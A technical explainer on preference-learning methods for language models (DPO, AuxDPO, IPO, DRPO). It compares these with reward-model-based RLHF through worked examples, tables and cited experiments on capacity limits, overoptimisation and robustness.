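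The formula works for the summaries of the beach post. The reference policy produces A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and with $\beta=1$ the exact solution produces them 18%, 29% and 53% of the time. The logarithms of the ratios of the exact solution's probabilities to the reference policy's are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by $\log Z=1.03$, so the differences between the rewards are unchanged.

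Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.12 if the policy already puts the preferred response ahead by 2, and 0.88 if it puts the rejected one ahead by 2. Without the weight, the policy could degenerate. An update needs only the probabilities of two existing texts, so the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

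### The reward inside the policy

DPO still infers a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which researchers call the implicit reward. DPO fits it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, just as developers fit a reward model. If labellers favour length, the implicit reward will too. If only ten comparisons concern invented details, how far the policy favours or avoids invention depends on those ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about overoptimisation, that direct objectives "change where the proxy appears" but don't eliminate the problem.

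Training directly on comparisons removes one source of lost reward, imperfect optimisation. The trained policy is always the exact solution for its own implicit reward, so any shortfall comes from an error in that reward, whether the error is due to the data, the choice model or the network.

In principle, DPO can learn anything a reward model can. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. But the proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution over responses, and a real network can represent only some of these distributions.

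### Which method wins with unlimited data

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse the case where the networks have limited capacity. They assume perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, the quantity both methods are meant to maximise.

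| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the language model represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-step training finds the best policy the network can represent, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy, and two-step training can do worse |
| No | No, and the classes match | The methods tie |
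| No | No, and the classes differ | Either method can win |

If only the language model is too weak, two-step training has the advantage. It learns the true reward exactly and then finds the policy with the highest reward among those the language model can represent, while DPO finds the one that best predicts people's choices, which may not have the highest reward. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO has the advantage, because two-step training passes the reward model's errors on to a policy that could have fitted the choices perfectly.

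The classes match when the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policies that the language model can represent. The tie then has a short proof. Both methods maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, so the learned reward is $\hat r=\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\hat\pi$ is DPO's policy. Training a policy $\pi$ against that reward means maximising

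$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which is highest when $\pi=\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning takes a long route to the policy DPO had already found.

Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses, can outperform both methods when the classes match but are too weak. The new comparisons improve the fit for the responses the policy now gives. They don't always help when only the language model is too weak, and Shi and colleagues give an example where online DPO still does worse than two-step training.

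They tested these results on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness reward model as the gold reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. When only one of the two was weak, the experiments agreed with the theory. When neither was weak, the theory predicts that the best possible policies from the two methods are equally good, but in training, reinforcement learning reached better policies than online DPO, and its advantage grew with the scale of the rewards. Their analysis suggests this is because online DPO's updates approximate the true objective less well when rewards are large.

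### How a limited policy can reverse a preference

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, look more closely at the case where the policy is too weak. They prove that DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's real ones, weighting each pair by how often people compared it:

$$r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{y,y'}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{y,y'}(r)\big).$$

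Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of implicit rewards the policy can represent, $r^*$ is the true reward, $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons of a pair, and $p_{y,y'}$ is the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$. If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, they determine which errors remain after DPO training.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and the probabilities of the responses are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. The table gives the results for $\beta=1$.

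| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 2 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-step training with the exact reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

People prefer response 1 to response 3, and the policy can reflect this only by raising $\theta$, which makes response 2 rarer. If most comparisons are between 1 and 3, DPO therefore suppresses response 2, the best response, and leaves the policy worse than before training. This happens even though the data are unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. Two-step training avoids the problem because a reward model can score response 2 separately.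 The reward model still needs some comparisons involving response 2, but with unlimited data a tiny share is enough.

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but it has far more possible responses than that, so changing the probability of one response changes many others. The example proves that this can reverse a preference, but doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

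The remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. If they were completely free, they could explain all the choices and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty that pushes them to satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0,$$

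where the gradient measures how the policy's log-probabilities respond to small changes at the starting point. Under this condition, adding $\delta$ to the reward would not change the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the policy.

In the example, the condition forces $\delta$ to be equal for responses 1 and 2, so $\delta$ can account for people preferring 1 to 3, but only $\theta$ can account for them preferring 2 to 1. With unlimited data on all three pairs, $\theta$ converges to −0.5 regardless of the mix of pairs, which gives the policy with an average reward of 2.20. This is still below the 2.42 of two-step training, because AuxDPO is guaranteed to match two-step training only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to its starting point.

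Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to such questions, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap. They mainly compared AuxDPO with other direct methods, so their results don't show how much of the gap between DPO and two-step training it closes.

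### When judging is easier than writing

Training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it usually works better in practice than training the policy directly on comparisons. This is despite the reward model being trained on the same comparisons, so that using it to score new responses adds no information about people's judgements. Developers also often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, which should make the two methods perform about equally.

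Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, investigated why by training Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised every policy with DPO, so that only the training data differed. They trained one policy directly on the human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and trained on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest.

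In tests with different amounts of human data, the policy trained with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT‑4o. The reward model even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons. Since the optimiser was the same, the benefit didn't depend on PPO.

Several explanations for the advantage failed. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second step hardly helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from having more examples. It also remained when all the compared summaries came from a single policy. One clue was that an ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices better than a policy's implicit reward, although both started from the same network and used the same data. The reward model was also better at picking summaries in best-of-$n$ sampling.

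Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. They compare this to a maze, where checking a route only means confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one means choosing the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a language model has to choose each word in light of everything that might follow, while a reward model scores the finished text. If networks learn simpler functions from less data, the reward model will become accurate from fewer comparisons than the policy would need. Reinforcement learning can then find the policy using computation instead of more comparisons.

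They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. Two-word summaries require hardly any planning, and the reward model improved their win rate by about one percentage point at most. In another test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how closely a summary matches the words of a human-written one. Anyone who can compute that score already knows the reference summary and could copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this test.

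The two-word result could have other explanations, since a dataset covers short summaries more thoroughly than long ones. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain in other ways because the summaries were of normal length. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation held up in tests where competing explanations failed. Their explanation also supports the original reason for using comparisons instead of demonstrations.

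Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same effect. A response consists of two tokens, and the reward depends on $d$ features of the first token, of which only $k$ matter, plus a simple score for the second. A reward model can look for a solution with few non-zero weights. A policy can't, because the value of a first token also depends on what is likely to come next. Its weights have to represent

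$$\text{reward of the first token}+\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{second token}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\text{reward of the second}/\beta}\right],$$

and the second term can involve all $d$ features.

With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while the policy's is at least of order $d/n$. If only $k = 10$ of $d = 4{,}096$ features matter, $k\log d$ is about 83, so, ignoring constants, the reward model needs dozens of comparisons where the policy needs thousands. The reward model's bound shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows, and beyond roughly 200,000 comparisons it no longer guarantees a smaller error than the policy's. A method that is slower to run, which searches directly for the few relevant features, has an error of order $k\log d/n$ and keeps the advantage at any $n$.

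The example also assumes that the weights for the second token are already known. But the GPT-2 experiments gave a similar result. With datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer, both at predicting which answer was better and which was safer.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to monitor, but its policies can still get worse with more training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$. GPT‑4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

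As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, performance often peaked after training on a quarter of the data, so one full pass through the dataset would be too much training. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. The formula $d(a-b\log d)$, which describes the gold reward in two-step reinforcement learning, also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. For a model of a given size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no clear relationship to the quality of the policy, so measuring how well the model predicts human choices wouldn't show when to stop training.

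Part of the cause is that the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that people compared. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the data contain one vote for response 1 over response 2 and one vote the other way. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever responses 1 and 2 are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each of them 0.01% of the time and response 3, which nobody has judged, the other 99.98%.

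The reward model in two-step training can also score response 3 wrongly, but the KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes, so moving nearly all the probability there would incur a penalty of about 1.1 nats. DPO's $\beta$ only scales the gaps between compared responses. In a small simulation with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and both related methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the compared sequences became less likely.

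DPO often makes even preferred responses less likely, since its loss falls as long as the probability of the rejected ones falls by a larger factor. Rafailov and colleagues found that some decline in the probability of preferred responses accompanied better summaries, but that the summaries got worse when the decline went too far.

### Optimising the chance of being preferred

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify two approximations in RLHF. It replaces comparisons of pairs with a score for each response, and it relies on a reward model to generalise to responses unlike those in its data. DPO avoids the separate reward model but keeps the scores. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the Bradley–Terry model and maximises how often people would prefer the policy's response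 $y$ to a response $y'$ from a fixed comparison policy $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, this also has an exact solution, with each response's win rate against $\mu$ in place of its reward. The same kind of rearrangement as in DPO leads to a loss on the policy alone:

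$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

Each comparison now pulls the gap towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, whereas in DPO a wider gap always lowers the loss. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap settles at the target of 5 if everyone prefers response 1. If 70% do, it settles at 2, the weighted average of +5 and −5. The next table converts these gaps into odds when the reference policy produces the two responses equally often.

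| People who prefer response 1 | Odds of response 1 under DPO | Odds under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4,800 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 150 to 1 |

Some of this difference comes from scale, since win rates range from 0 to 1 and rewards don't. A developer could compensate by choosing a larger $\beta$ for DPO, but no value of $\beta$ limits DPO when the votes are unanimous. Real datasets usually contain one vote per pair, so nearly every pair looks unanimous. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also attributes DPO's overoptimisation to its implicit reward, which is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did, and their largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO.

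IPO also remains well defined when people's preferences go in circles. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a measure of such cycles, called triangle-curl, to separate the error they cause from the error caused by a network too weak to represent the right scores. A larger network can reduce only the second error.

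However, IPO still depends on a score for each response. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's objective as ordinary RLHF in which the reward of a response is its average chance of beating one from the reference policy. This reward is a Borda count, with opponents weighted by how often the reference policy produces them, so IPO shares the weaknesses of that voting rule. In the cycle above, if all three responses are equally common, each wins half the time and IPO leaves the policy unchanged.

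Collecting new comparisons during training removes the fixed opponent. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on comparisons between the current policy's responses is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. This connects IPO to Nash learning from human feedback.

### Methods that need only one of two models to be right

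IPO and DPO both use the reference policy's probabilities, which a developer may not know, since public datasets often contain responses from other language models or a mixture of them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that direct methods go wrong if the assumed reference policy is incorrect, while PPO is less sensitive to this error but depends heavily on the reward model. Their method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), tolerates an error in either the preference model or the reference policy, as long as the other is correct.

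DRPO estimates how often people would prefer a new policy's responses to the reference policy's. One way to do this is to fit a model $\hat g$ that predicts people's choices and average its predictions. Another is to reweight the recorded votes, counting a response more heavily if the new policy gives it more often. DRPO starts with the predictions and uses reweighted votes to correct them. For a pair $Y_1,Y_2$, with $Z=1$ if the labeller preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise, the correction is the average of

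$$\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(Y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_1\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(Y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_2\mid x)}\right)\big(Z-\hat g(x,Y_1,Y_2)\big).$$

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, 70% of people prefer A, and a new policy always gives A. Half the time the reference policy also gives A, which counts as half a win, and the other half it gives B, so the new policy's true win rate is 60%. The table shows what DRPO estimates if $\hat g$ wrongly predicts an even split, or if the developer wrongly thinks the reference policy gives A only 25% of the time.

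| | Prediction alone | Correction | DRPO estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preference model is wrong | 50% | +10 points | 60% |
| Only the reference policy is wrong | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Both are wrong | 50% | +20 points | 70% |

If $\hat g$ is correct, its errors average zero, so weighting them incorrectly does no harm. If the reference policy is correct, the weighted errors measure exactly how far off the prediction is. DRPO then chooses the policy that maximises the estimated win rate minus the usual KL penalty.

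The guarantee holds for large samples, and the weights are hard to use with long texts because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. Xu and colleagues cap the ratios to keep training stable. The correction is incomplete whenever the cap takes effect, so the practical version is less robust than the theorem implies.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, add two terms to the loss of a simple reward-based preference model and compute them with a second, more flexible preference model. If the reference policy is correct, the two terms cancel on average, so the method estimates the same reward as it would without them, but with less random error. It works with either DPO or two-step training. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, evaluators preferred its responses to the baselines'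 77% to 81% of the time.

This reduces the damage from having few comparisons, but it doesn't correct a reward model of the wrong form, because the fit still converges to the best approximation that form allows. DRPO can correct a mistaken model of people's choices, but it still optimises the policy for those choices. If labellers prefer a persuasive wrong answer 60% of the time, DRPO will train the policy to give the wrong answer more often, even when its estimate of that preference is accurate.
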